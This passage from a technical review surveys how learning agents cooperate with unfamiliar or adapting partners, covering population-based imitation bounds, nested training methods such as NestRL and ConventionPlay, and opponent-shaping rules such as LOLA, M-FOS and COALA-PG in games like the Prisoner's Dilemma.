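where γ is a constant from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.5, nine identical rounds bring the factor down to about 1.001.

This condition rules out more than grudges. When L = 0, it compares every pair of histories, so any action Bob ever takes must have positive probability after every history. Exact tit-for-tat fails because Bob's probability of cooperating is either 0 or 1, depending on Alice's last action. If Bob instead copies her last action with probability p and does the opposite otherwise, he satisfies the condition only if p/(1 − p) is at most 1/(1 − γ).

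One of their efficient algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With γ that small, Bob could copy Alice at most 8/15 of the time (53%), barely more than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The algorithm minimises a substitute for policy regret, and this substitute only considers changing Alice's strategy in one round at a time.

Another of their algorithms minimises the full measure and can handle a Bob who copies her much more reliably, as long as he has a limited memory, sometimes picks an action at random and changes his strategy only slowly. The number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε grows as 1/ε⁴. If the total change in his strategy stays the same, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for a √T guarantee.

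### Consistent and compatible populations

All of these methods learn by playing with Bob. If his community has already worked out how to cooperate, Alice may be able to learn from recordings of its members instead. Loftin and colleagues study this in repeated two-player matrix games in which each player's payoffs depend on a private type, such as being experienced or cautious. The published version of their paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025), gives the example of two surgeons who repeatedly operate together. In the payoff table, Alice is the experienced surgeon and Bob is the inexperienced one, and each cell shows her payoff followed by his.

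| | Bob is fast | Bob is balanced | Bob is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is fast | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Alice is balanced | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| Alice is cautious | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

The pair is at a Nash equilibrium if both players are balanced or both are cautious. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Only the cautious equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, because it gives each player 7 and the balanced one gives each player 6.

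Bob is consistent if, whatever his partner does, his average external regret over T rounds is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Two surgeons are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each earns at most ε less per round than they would in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Two consistent surgeons could settle on the balanced approach, because neither would have done better with another fixed action, but each would earn 1 less per round than in a compatible pair.

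Alice's task is to be as good a partner to Bob as another member of his population would be. Her altruistic regret over T rounds is

Σ [u* − uₜ],

where uₜ is Bob's payoff in round t and u* is his payoff in whichever Pareto-optimal equilibrium is worst for him.

Consistency alone doesn't give Alice enough information. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on the other's action. One of Alice's two actions gives Bob 4 and the other gives him 2, and his type determines which is which. Bob's actions don't affect his own payoff, so he has no external regret however he plays, and his behaviour need not reveal his type. If it doesn't, Alice can only guess, even with unlimited recordings of other members, and Bob receives on average 1 less per round than he would if she knew his type.

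Compatibility alone is also insufficient, because it says nothing about how members treat outsiders. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct a game with N actions, in which the last action pays the player who takes it nothing and each of the others pays 1. Members of the population begin by testing each other:

1. In the first k − 1 rounds, each player chooses an almost random sequence of paying actions, which serves as a challenge.
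2. In round k, each player has to answer with the action that a secret table assigns to the other's challenge.
3. If both answers are right, they continue to take paying actions. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob takes the worthless action for the rest of the game.

Bob gains nothing from this punishment, but only a consistency requirement would rule it out. With 11 actions and a six-round test, there are 100,000 possible challenges. The proof shows that any learning method with fewer than about 100,000 recordings has an altruistic regret of at least 0.17 per round after the test. With a million recordings, this lower bound falls to 0.017.

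### How many recordings a handshake requires

Even a population with both properties can confuse an outsider who gets its opening handshake wrong. To estimate how many recordings Alice needs to learn a handshake of k rounds, Loftin and colleagues suppose that all N²ᵏ possible openings are equally likely and that her recordings contain M of them. She faces one that she has not seen with probability 1 − M/N²ᵏ. She then has to guess her k moves, and she gets them all right with probability 1/Nᵏ. Her chance of failing is therefore

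(1 − 1/Nᵏ) × (1 − M/N²ᵏ).

To keep this at or below δ, she needs

M ≥ N²ᵏ × [1 − δ/(1 − 1/Nᵏ)].

The preprint gives the order of M as N²ᵏ in the theorem but N³ᵏ in the proof; solving the inequality gives N²ᵏ. A five-round handshake with two actions has 1,024 possible openings, and Alice must have seen 972 of them to keep her chance of failure below 5%. She would need about 3,000 randomly chosen recordings to see that many different openings.

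This calculation assumes that Alice learns nothing about one opening from seeing another. If every type identified itself by a fixed sequence of moves, she could learn the sequences separately and would need far fewer recordings.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replace the count with a bound based on the challenge test. For populations with both properties, the number of recordings needed is at least of order N^(k−2). This is only 8 for the same handshake, but it still grows exponentially with k. Bob can remain consistent as long as the handshake takes up no more than about a fraction ε of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, k can be 11, so with ten actions N^(k−2) is a billion.

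### Imitate, then commit

If Bob were only compatible, Alice would have to imitate a member perfectly to the end, since any mistake could trigger a permanent punishment. If he is also consistent, she can stop imitating once the two of them have established a good pattern of play. The imitate-then-commit strategy works as follows:

1. For the first T₀ rounds, Alice looks up the history of the current game in the recordings and chooses each action as often as members did after that history. If the history is not there, she chooses at random.
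2. She calculates z(i, j), the fraction of these rounds in which she took action i and Bob took action j.
3. She picks one of Bob's actions j at random, with probability z(j), the fraction of rounds in which he took it.
4. For the rest of the game, she takes each action i with probability z(i, j)/z(j), which is how often she took it in the rounds when Bob took j.

Suppose that after 20 rounds of imitation, Alice and Bob have both been balanced in ten rounds and both cautious in the other ten. Bob has averaged 6.5. Alice now tosses a coin once to decide whether to be balanced or cautious in every later round. Bob's best response is to match her choice, which earns him 6 in one case and 7 in the other, so his expected payoff is still 6.5.

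She must commit to one approach, which preserves the coordination that made the original pattern work. If she tossed a new coin every round, Bob could not tell which approach was coming, and his best option would be to stay cautious, for an average of (5 + 7)/2 = 6.

The same reasoning works for any pattern. If Alice commits to the mixture for action j and Bob always replies with j, his expected payoff, averaged over her choice of j, is

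Σ over j of z(j) × Σ over i of [z(i, j)/z(j)] × u(i, j) = Σ over i and j of z(i, j) × u(i, j),

where u(i, j) is his payoff. The right-hand side is exactly what he averaged during the imitation period. His best response to each mixture earns at least as much as replying with j, and a consistent Bob ends up doing nearly as well as a best response. Alice therefore doesn't have to work out his type or know his payoffs.

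Bob's external regret is measured over the whole game, so he may keep responding to her earlier moves for a while after she commits. This matters little if the imitation period is a small part of the game.

### Five rounds or a hundred

With K recordings, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues bound the average altruistic regret per round, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by

d(K) + ε₁ + δ₁ + (1 − T₀/T) × (ε₀ + δ₀).

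The constants ε₀ and δ₀ measure how far Bob falls short of perfect consistency over the whole game, and ε₁ and δ₁ how far pairs fall short of perfect compatibility over the first T₀ rounds. The cost of imperfect imitation is

d(K) = min{1, N^(2(T₀+1)) × T₀ × log K / K}.

The table gives the exponential term for a game with two actions.

| Rounds of imitation | N^(2(T₀+1)) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 |
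| 100 | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

In a 100-round game, imitating only the first five rounds therefore reduces the exponential term by a factor of about 10⁵⁷. Even so, Alice needs about three million recordings to guarantee that d(K) falls to 0.1. Far fewer may be enough, since the proven minimum for a five-round handshake is only of order 8. Nobody has yet shown where the true requirement lies between these figures.

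Five rounds of imitation will also often be too few, because the guarantee requires members to do well on average over the whole imitation period, including the handshake. If a five-round handshake earns nothing and every later round earns the maximum of 1, Alice has to imitate for 50 rounds to bring the average shortfall down to 0.1. The exponential term then rises to about 5 × 10³⁰.

Imitate-then-commit needs very different resources from the optimistic learner. It uses no practice with Bob himself, and each decision requires only a table lookup or a random draw. Nearly all of what it needs is recordings of other members. The formal setup assumes that these recordings include the players' private types, which recordings of real people seldom do, but the published algorithm uses only the players' moves.

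Low altruistic regret doesn't guarantee that Alice does well either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives Bob 1 per round. If Alice always cooperates and Bob always defects, he gets 3 per round and she gets 0. Her altruistic regret is then −2 per round, which makes her an excellent partner by this measure. This is less of a problem when the two share their payoffs, or when what is good for Bob is usually good for Alice, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect in practical tasks.

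The restriction to matrix games is harder to get around. To treat the kitchen as a matrix game, each "action" would have to be a strategy for a whole shift, so N would be 2⁵⁰. Even one shift of imitation would then make the exponential term N⁴, or 2²⁰⁰. Carroll and colleagues could train useful imitations of Overcooked players from a handful of recordings per kitchen because a network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The bound treats all histories as unrelated, so it doesn't account for this generalisation.

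## Training against partners that adapt

A designer who has decided how Bob is likely to adapt can also build partners that adapt that way for Alice to practise with. Two methods from 2026 do this. Both follow a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level of strategies responds to the levels below it. Loftin and Oliehoek suggested this hierarchy as a way around their impossibility theorem.

Biswas and colleagues call their method NestRL, and it builds the hierarchy from the bottom up:

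1. Level 0 agents are hand-written programs. Each one makes a single recipe, whatever its partner does.
2. Level 1 agents train by reinforcement learning with the level 0 agents. They don't know in advance which recipe their partner makes, so they learn to find out and join in.
3. Alice, the level 2 agent, trains with a set of level 1 agents whose networks no longer change.

This approximates a level 2 I-POMDP. A recurrent network produces an embedding of everything Alice has seen and done, and her policy relies on that embedding rather than on a calculation of what Bob believes.

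### Choosing one of three salads

The test kitchen has a divider that neither cook can cross. The cooks can make a salad of lettuce and onion, tomato and carrot, or potato and broccoli. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so both cooks have to choose the same salad. They chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers it. They have 40 time steps and no way to talk. The same pair plays a round of five consecutive episodes, and both cooks can use what happened earlier in the round.

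A harder version has a larger kitchen, six recipes and 80 time steps. Each adaptive partner can make only two of the recipes, and Alice doesn't know which two.

### Why freeze each level?

If Alice and Bob learned at the same time, they could settle on a single salad, as self-play agents do, or develop private signals. For example, Alice might happen to turn around before fetching a tomato, and Bob might come to rely on it. A frozen Bob can't help develop such signals because his reactions no longer change.

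Biswas and colleagues compared nested training with joint training, in which both agents keep updating. Jointly trained agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but 18.75% with unfamiliar ones. Some failed completely even with a partner that had settled on the same salad, so their conventions with their training partners must have covered more than the choice of recipe. The success rate of agents with nested training fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. Freezing may not explain the whole difference, since the nested agents also practised with ten partners.

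Biswas and colleagues also offer a proof that nested training does not collapse to a single convention. They assume that the level 0 agents are fixed and follow incompatible conventions, and that every later agent trains with a finite set of agents from the level below and learns a distinct best response to each.

The second assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, because an agent with distinct responses to different partners has not collapsed. It can also be false in the three-salad kitchen, where every level 1 agent can make all three salads. An Alice who always starts on tomato and carrot therefore has one response that works with all of them. In the experiments she stayed flexible anyway, and succeeded about 95% of the time with the level 0 agents, who never change recipe.

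Ruling out private signals requires a further condition. Level 0 agents send no signals, so nothing in a level 1 agent's training determines how it reacts to one. If a level 1 agent happened to fetch a carrot when Alice turned, Alice could learn to exploit that. Training Alice with partners from ten random seeds makes this less likely to work, provided that the partners' accidental reactions differ.

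### The drop from static to adaptive partners

The main experiment used six network designs. LIAM, its variant LIAMX and LILI learn a representation of the partner. Generalist and PACE carry information from one episode to the next, and PACE also learns to identify its partner. The sixth is NestRL's own design. Ordinary training used only static level 0 agents as partners, and all six designs reached a success rate of about 95% with such agents. The table gives their success rates with adaptive level 1 partners that were not used in training.

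| Network design | Ordinary training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |

In this test, agents with ordinary training lose between a third and two thirds of the success they had with static partners. An agent trained only with level 0 agents is a level 1 agent, so the test pairs two followers that each tend to wait for the other.

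Nested training helped every design, and with it three of the alternative designs matched or beat NestRL's own. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the choice of training partners, not the network. But each design faced its own set of level 1 partners, so small differences between rows mean little.

In the six-recipe kitchen, NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes, while the alternatives succeeded in 28% to 41%. Only NestRL had nested training there, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training and how much from the network.

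Biswas and colleagues also tried a simpler foraging task, in which two agents must load the same one of three fruits at the same moment. In this task, every method faced the same adaptive partners. NestRL succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 58% for Generalist, the next best method, though again only NestRL had nested training. With static partners, every method succeeded 93% to 95% of the time.

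Alice might do even better with these adaptive partners by always going for the same type of fruit. The level 0 programs each do this, and the level 1 agents succeed with them 93% to 95% of the time. If Alice ran one of those programs, she should succeed in about 94% of episodes, which is better than NestRL. But with a static partner who goes for a type of fruit chosen at random, she would succeed only about a third of the time. Unlike this fixed strategy, NestRL can do well with both kinds of partner, but a success rate with adaptive partners alone doesn't measure that.

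The same pattern appears with GPT-6.1, a language model with no training on the task. It chose among skills such as "chop" and "deliver" while a simple program handled the movement. With adaptive partners in the three-salad kitchen, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with NestRL's 82%, because any recipe works there if the partner will follow. In the six-recipe kitchen, its success rate fell to 33%. That rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth, so it learned what its partner could make, but slowly.

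### Waiting, leading and probing

To see how the agents coordinated, Biswas and colleagues recorded when each one committed to a recipe, which they took to be the moment it first picked up an ingredient of the salad that later reached the plate.

Level 1 agents learned to wait for their partners to commit first. With a level 0 partner in the three-salad kitchen, they committed second in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps after their partner. In the six-recipe kitchen, where they had more to find out, they committed second in 94% of episodes, typically 16 steps after their partner.

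Alice, who had practised with these followers, learned to lead. She committed first in 79.6% of episodes in the three-salad kitchen and 88.1% in the other kitchen. When she led in the three-salad kitchen, her partner's first ingredient belonged to her recipe 84% of the time. The other designs committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes after ordinary training. Biswas and colleagues report nested results for four of them, which committed first in 73% to 94% of episodes.

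Alice's success did not depend significantly on who committed first, but the analysis leaves out every episode in which no salad reached the plate. Those episodes include the deadlocks that leading is supposed to prevent, so the result does not necessarily undermine the explanation.

Leading is riskier in the six-recipe kitchen, because Bob may be unable to make what Alice chooses. She can use her first ingredient to test whether he can, since she can put it back. If Bob could use it, he typically fetched his own ingredient 12 steps later, compared with 29 if he couldn't. Alice almost always waited for such a sign before putting anything on the plate, which she could not undo.

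But she seldom recovered from a wrong first choice. In 61% of those episodes, she switched to something Bob could make, and 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded. None succeeded without a switch, so her overall chance of success after a wrong first choice was about 13% (0.61 × 0.21).

She did well because her first choice suited Bob 87% of the time. If she guessed among the three types of partner in the first episode of each round and always knew the answer afterwards, the figure would be (1/3 + 4)/5, which is also 87%. This suggests that she learned much of what she knew about Bob's abilities from earlier episodes, and that she rarely worked it out early enough to succeed in the current one.

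### Twenty-five people

In the human study, 25 people recruited online played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE in the three-salad kitchen. Teams with NestRL delivered in 199 of 250 episodes (79.6%), and teams with PACE in 130 of 250 (52.0%, p = 0.024). The delivery rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE. Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale.

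With so few people, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 51 percentage points. The study used a version of PACE with only ordinary training, which scored 56% in simulation, compared with 83% for the nested version. A study that included the nested version could show whether people benefit from NestRL's network or, as the simulations suggest, from its training partners.

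The rise within each round is also hard to interpret. Biswas and colleagues credit it to NestRL's adaptation, but an agent may simply be easier for people to learn when it leads. Alice's training prepared her for a person who follows, and we can't tell from the scores alone who adjusted.

### Partners who can follow only so far

In the three-salad kitchen, all recipes are equally good, so Alice needs only to agree on one. Sriraman and colleagues study the case in which some conventions pay more than others and Bob can follow some but not all of them. Alice may then have to give up a convention that already works to find out whether he can manage a better one. Robert Loftin, who co-wrote the impossibility proof, is also one of the authors. Sriraman and colleagues first posted the method, ConventionPlay, in April 2026, and an October version gives the full results. It works as follows:

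1. Train 30 or 40 level 0 agents in self-play, from different random seeds.
2. Pair them all with one another and record the scores. Agents that score well with the same partners go into one group, which stands for a convention. The designer has to specify the number of groups.
3. For each level 1 agent, pick at least two of the conventions but not all of them. Train it with level 0 agents that follow those conventions.
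4. Train Alice with the level 0 and level 1 agents together.

The grouping also gives more weight to conventions that self-play rarely finds. In a separate test, one of four conventions was much easier to find than the rest. Choosing a convention at random, then a partner that uses it, raised an agent's reward by about 40% compared with drawing partners directly from the population.

Sriraman and colleagues tested Alice in three tasks. The first is the matching game with eight actions and 20 rounds. In the second, two agents must meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, two agents build an object by one of five methods, each with its own tools. Only one agent can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so the agent without the object should be preparing the next tool.

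Alice played with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: fixed partners with one convention, level 1 partners trained on a separate set of level 0 agents, and hand-written adaptive partners. In the matching game, a hand-written partner repeats a default action until Alice plays one specific other action, then plays that action for the rest of the game.

The next table gives Alice's reward as a percentage of the highest reward possible with each partner, for the versions in which every convention has a different payoff. The column for Cui and colleagues shows results for their five-level hierarchy, in which each level trains with a mixture of all the lower ones. The hierarchy's level 1 agents practise with every convention, so none of them is deliberately limited to only some conventions.

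| Task | Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Cui and colleagues | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 95 | 93 | 86 |
| | Trained adaptive | 39 | 42 | 81 |
| | Hand-written adaptive | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 87 | 88 | 97 |
| | Trained adaptive | 75 | 74 | 91 |
| | Hand-written adaptive | 63 | 63 | 78 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 53 | 61 | 63 |
| | Trained adaptive | 18 | 4 | 67 |
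| | Hand-written adaptive | 28 | 11 | 68 |

With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay scores much higher than the other methods in most of these tests. The other methods score low in Task-Relay because the agents deadlock as they did in the salad kitchen, each waiting for the other to commit.

This evidence is stronger than NestRL's because the hand-written partners don't come from the training procedure that produced Alice's practice partners. But ConventionPlay is only two points ahead with these partners in the matching game. Alice may have to try several actions before she finds the one that Bob will follow, and each wrong guess uses up one of the 20 rounds.

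Probing also has a drawback when Bob can't adapt. With a fixed partner committed to the worst convention in the matching game, most other methods adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0% to 5%, which is about right for raw reward when every convention has a different payoff but too low in other cases. In the version of Task-Relay where only some payoffs differ, ConventionPlay earned 74% of the maximum reward with fixed partners, compared with 81% for the best alternative.

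When all conventions paid the same, ConventionPlay had no consistent advantage, since any shared convention was then as good as any other.

### The price of another level

Neither method uses partner data, but both add training computation, because the adaptive partners have to learn before Alice can practise with them.

In NestRL's foraging task, Alice and her ten level 1 partners each trained for 30 million steps, or 330 million in total. The level 0 agents were programs that needed no training, so an agent that practised only with them took 30 million steps. The six-recipe kitchen used 30 level 1 partners, which makes 31 training runs. Biswas and colleagues used eight RTX 8000 graphics processors but don't say how long training took.

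If all the agents at one level share the same ten partners from the level below, each further level adds ten runs, so a level 3 agent would take 21 runs and a level 4 agent 31. The number of runs grows much more slowly than the number of POMDPs in an exact I-POMDP, which multiplies with every level, because training reuses the same frozen partners instead of solving a new problem for every possible belief.

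ConventionPlay trains its level 0 agents too, and in two of its tasks they account for a large part of the computation.

| Task | Whole level 0 population | Each level 1 agent | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 0.5 million steps | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Landmarks | 300 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Task-Relay | 450 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |

Ten level 1 agents would add 75 million steps in Task-Relay, or 17% of what the level 0 population takes. In the matching game they would add 16 million steps, or 32 times what the level 0 population takes there. Sriraman and colleagues don't state how many level 1 agents they used, but they found that performance improved with more agents up to a moderate number and then levelled off.

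Once trained, both versions of Alice choose each action with a pass through a small recurrent network. Neither paper reports the time per decision.

### Partners the tests leave out

NestRL's unfamiliar partners were trained in the same way as Alice's practice partners, with the same level 0 programs but new random seeds. Biswas and colleagues tried to make the test harder by choosing two sets of level 1 agents that scored poorly when paired with each other. But two followers that both wait will score poorly together however similar they are, so a low score doesn't prove that the two sets adapt in different ways.

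Apart from the people, all the adaptive partners in both studies also adapt only within narrow limits. Their weights stay fixed, and they start over each round or episode. They recognise what Alice is doing and pick a response from those they already have. A real Bob could learn a recipe he didn't know, or take 50 episodes to give up an old habit. Neither study includes the second case, which made short trials fail with a partner who used fictitious play.

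Biswas and colleagues present NestRL as an application of the cognitive-hierarchy remedy. The experiments support the idea behind it. Alice can learn both to lead and to follow if Bob is at level 0 or 1 and his conventions resemble those in training.

However, the remedy was meant to allow a guarantee, and neither method comes with a bound on the reward Alice could lose. ConventionPlay's results also suggest that limiting how deeply Bob reasons is not enough, because the designer also has to anticipate what Bob can do. The method of Cui and colleagues trains with adaptive partners at several levels of reasoning, yet it did badly with partners who could follow only some conventions.

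Bob might also reason at Alice's level, and then both could try to lead with different salads. Biswas and colleagues leave higher-level partners to future work.

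## Learners that influence each other's learning

In the salad kitchen, the two agents have a common interest even when both try to lead. If Alice and Bob instead have separate payoffs, each may also try to steer the other's learning towards an outcome that suits only the one doing the steering.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the earlier tit-for-tat example gives the version below, with Alice's payoff first.

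| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If Alice cooperates in a fraction p of rounds and Bob in a fraction q, she averages 2q − p and he averages 2p − q. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

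Repeating the game gives Alice a reason to cooperate only if Bob reciprocates strongly enough. Suppose Bob reacts only to her last action, and his probability of cooperating is higher by r if she cooperated than if she defected. Each time she cooperates, she loses 1 now and expects to gain 2r in the next round, so cooperating benefits her only if r is above 1/2. If Bob's two probabilities start as random numbers between 0 and 1, r is above 1/2 only one time in eight. A naive learner, who treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, will therefore usually learn to defect. Once Alice always defects, Bob has no reason to cooperate either.

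### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule called LOLA that takes the partner's learning into account. Instead of asking how well her strategy does against Bob's current one, Alice asks how well it will do after he has learned from it. She maximises

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B).

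Here θ_A and θ_B are the numbers that define the two strategies, such as the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. V_A and V_B are the players' expected total rewards. The gradient ∇_B V_B is the direction in which changing θ_B would raise V_B fastest, and η is the size of the step that Alice expects Bob to take.

For small steps, this leads to the update

δ ∇_A V_A + δη (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A ∇_B V_B,

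where δ is the size of Alice's own step. The first term is what a naive learner would use. The second multiplies Alice's benefit from a change in Bob's strategy by the effect of her strategy on the direction of his learning. It contains a second derivative, which is hard to estimate accurately from sampled games.

A simple case shows how the extra term can produce reciprocity. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability q whatever happened before. Alice cooperates with probability y after he defects and y + r after he cooperates. Their average payoffs are

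V_A = 2q − y − rq and V_B = 2y + 2rq − q.

A naive Alice lowers both y and r, because both reduce her payoff. LOLA's extra term is zero for y, since unconditional generosity doesn't affect Bob's incentive to cooperate. Rewarding his cooperation does, so the extra term for r is 2η(2 − r). If r is 0 and q is 0.5, the naive term pushes r down by 0.5 and the extra term pushes it up by 4η. If η is above 1/8, Alice therefore starts to reciprocate while y keeps falling, which moves her towards tit-for-tat.

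In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points per round and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02. (These scores include an added 2 points because the original experiments used payoffs 2 points lower than those used here.) Foerster and colleagues also paired agents that used different learning rules. Second-order LOLA, in the last row, assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA.

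| Alice | Bob | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

When Alice uses LOLA and Bob is a naive learner, Bob earns less than Alice but far more than he would with another naive learner. Alice does better with LOLA whichever of the two ordinary rules Bob uses. Second-order LOLA gives Bob no further advantage.

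LOLA also had the highest average score in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against four established learning algorithms, including Q-learning. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar learners, because LOLA's prediction of how the other agent learns was wrong for some of these algorithms.

However, the tournament used the exact version of LOLA, which needs Bob's payoffs and the numbers that define his strategy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without access to those numbers in the Coin Game, played on a 3 × 3 grid. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's networks, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate those networks from observed play. If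 indiscriminate play gives 50%, estimation removed about two thirds of the improvement.

### When both look ahead

Two LOLA agents each assume that the other is a naive learner, and both are wrong. The matching game shows how this can cause harm. Let p and q be the probabilities that Alice and Bob choose action 1, so their shared payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). LOLA changes p in proportion to

(2q − 1) + 2η(2p − 1).

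The first term pulls Alice towards the action that Bob favours, and the second towards the one she already favours. Sticking to her own preference works if Bob is naive, because he will learn to match her. But suppose both use LOLA, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Alice's first term is −0.8 and her second is 1.6η, so if η is above 0.5 she becomes even more likely to choose action 1. By the same calculation, Bob becomes more likely to choose action 2. Each acts as if the other will adapt, so they end up never matching.

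Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) describe this behaviour as "arrogant" in *COLA*. They examined the obvious remedy of having Alice assume that Bob uses LOLA, then that he assumes she does, and so on. In a simple game with an assumed learning rate of 0.1, their measure of inconsistency fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA, but with a learning rate of 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072. Each further order also normally requires higher derivatives.

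COLA trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates that are each correct given the other. It needs only second derivatives, and it converged over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it achieved nearly the highest possible total payoff, though it did not learn tit-for-tat. But it assumes even more shared information, because it uses both players' payoffs and strategies to calculate the updates.

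LOLA can move away from stable points at which ordinary learning would settle. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can do so too, although researchers had blamed the problem on inconsistency. Stable Opponent Shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as a blend of LOLA and a more stable rule, has strong convergence guarantees but still treats the partner as naive.

### Many updates as one long episode

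One learning step is a short horizon if Bob needs a hundred steps to change his habits. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid both the short horizon and the derivatives by treating Bob's whole learning process as one long task. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows in simple games:

1. Alice chooses a strategy for the next game on the basis of the strategies that both players used in the last one.
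2. They play the game, and Bob updates his strategy with his own learning rule.
3. After 100 such games, Alice adjusts the way she chooses strategies, to raise her total reward over the whole series.

Alice doesn't need to know Bob's learning rule, but she does need to experience its effects often enough. A version for larger games uses records of past play instead of the strategies themselves.

M-FOS learned extortion when it was trained with naive learners. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in this game can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortionate player forces one that gives it the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Suppose Alice always defects after Bob defects and cooperates with probability 0.8 after he cooperates. If he cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, she cooperates in 0.8q of them. She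 averages 2q − 0.8q = 1.2q and he averages 1.6q − q = 0.6q, so whatever strategy he uses, she gets twice as much as he does. His best response is to cooperate in every round, which earns him 0.6 and her 1.2, whereas each would get 1 if she played tit-for-tat.

M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first paired each with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with the other M-FOS agent. The resulting pairs cooperated and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents.

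Opponent shaping needs a lot of data, because Alice has to watch Bob learn many times. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified version of M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table, and proved an upper bound on the data it needs. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the size of the game's state and action spaces.

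The reason is that each possible pair of strategies is a separate state of the long task. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, a player can be in five situations, counting the start, with two actions in each. If each player stores one estimate per situation and action, the two players store 20 in total. Rounding each estimate to one of ten levels still leaves 10²⁰ combinations. Neural networks generalise, so they don't have to visit every combination, and the bound therefore doesn't predict what M-FOS needs in practice. But Fung and colleagues also found exponential growth in their experiments with a small two-action game. Their analysis covers only naive partners.

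### Every game in the batch

Reinforcement learners like Bob usually average each update over a batch of games, so one action by Alice has a small effect on his update, but the update then affects every game in the next batch. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule, COALA-PG, that accounts for these effects correctly.

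If Bob learns from B games at once, the rule makes each of Alice's actions more or less likely according to

(1/B) × [reward in the rest of this game + total reward in all later games of all B series].

For example, suppose B is 16 and Alice gains 1 point by defecting in one game. This shifts Bob slightly towards defection, which lowers her score by 0.1 points in each of the next 16 games. She loses 1.6 points in those games, a net loss of 0.6. COALA-PG weighs the gain of 1 against the total loss of 1.6, so it discourages her from defecting. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the M-FOS rule weighs the gain of 1 against the average later loss of 0.1, so it encourages her to defect.

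COALA-PG needs no higher derivatives and no access to Bob's strategy or learning rule. Alice uses a single recurrent network whose memory runs across many games, so it can detect signs of how Bob is changing. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had already simplified M-FOS in this way, but it trained the network by evolution, a trial-and-error search over whole networks. COALA-PG instead gives a direct, unbiased estimate of how to improve the network.

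In the Prisoner's Dilemma tests, Bob updated after every batch of 16 ten-round games, and each trial contained 20 batches. A group of four learning-aware agents trained with naive learners in 75% of trials and with each other in the rest, without being told which kind of partner they had. Over five random seeds, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and extort naive learners. M-FOS agents with the same network ended in mutual defection, as did agents trained by a rule that ignored the other games in the batch. Lu and colleagues had reported cooperation using small tables of probabilities and exact rewards, and these tests show that their result depended on those conditions.

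LOLA also led to cooperation with the larger network, but it still needed access to its partner's parameters.

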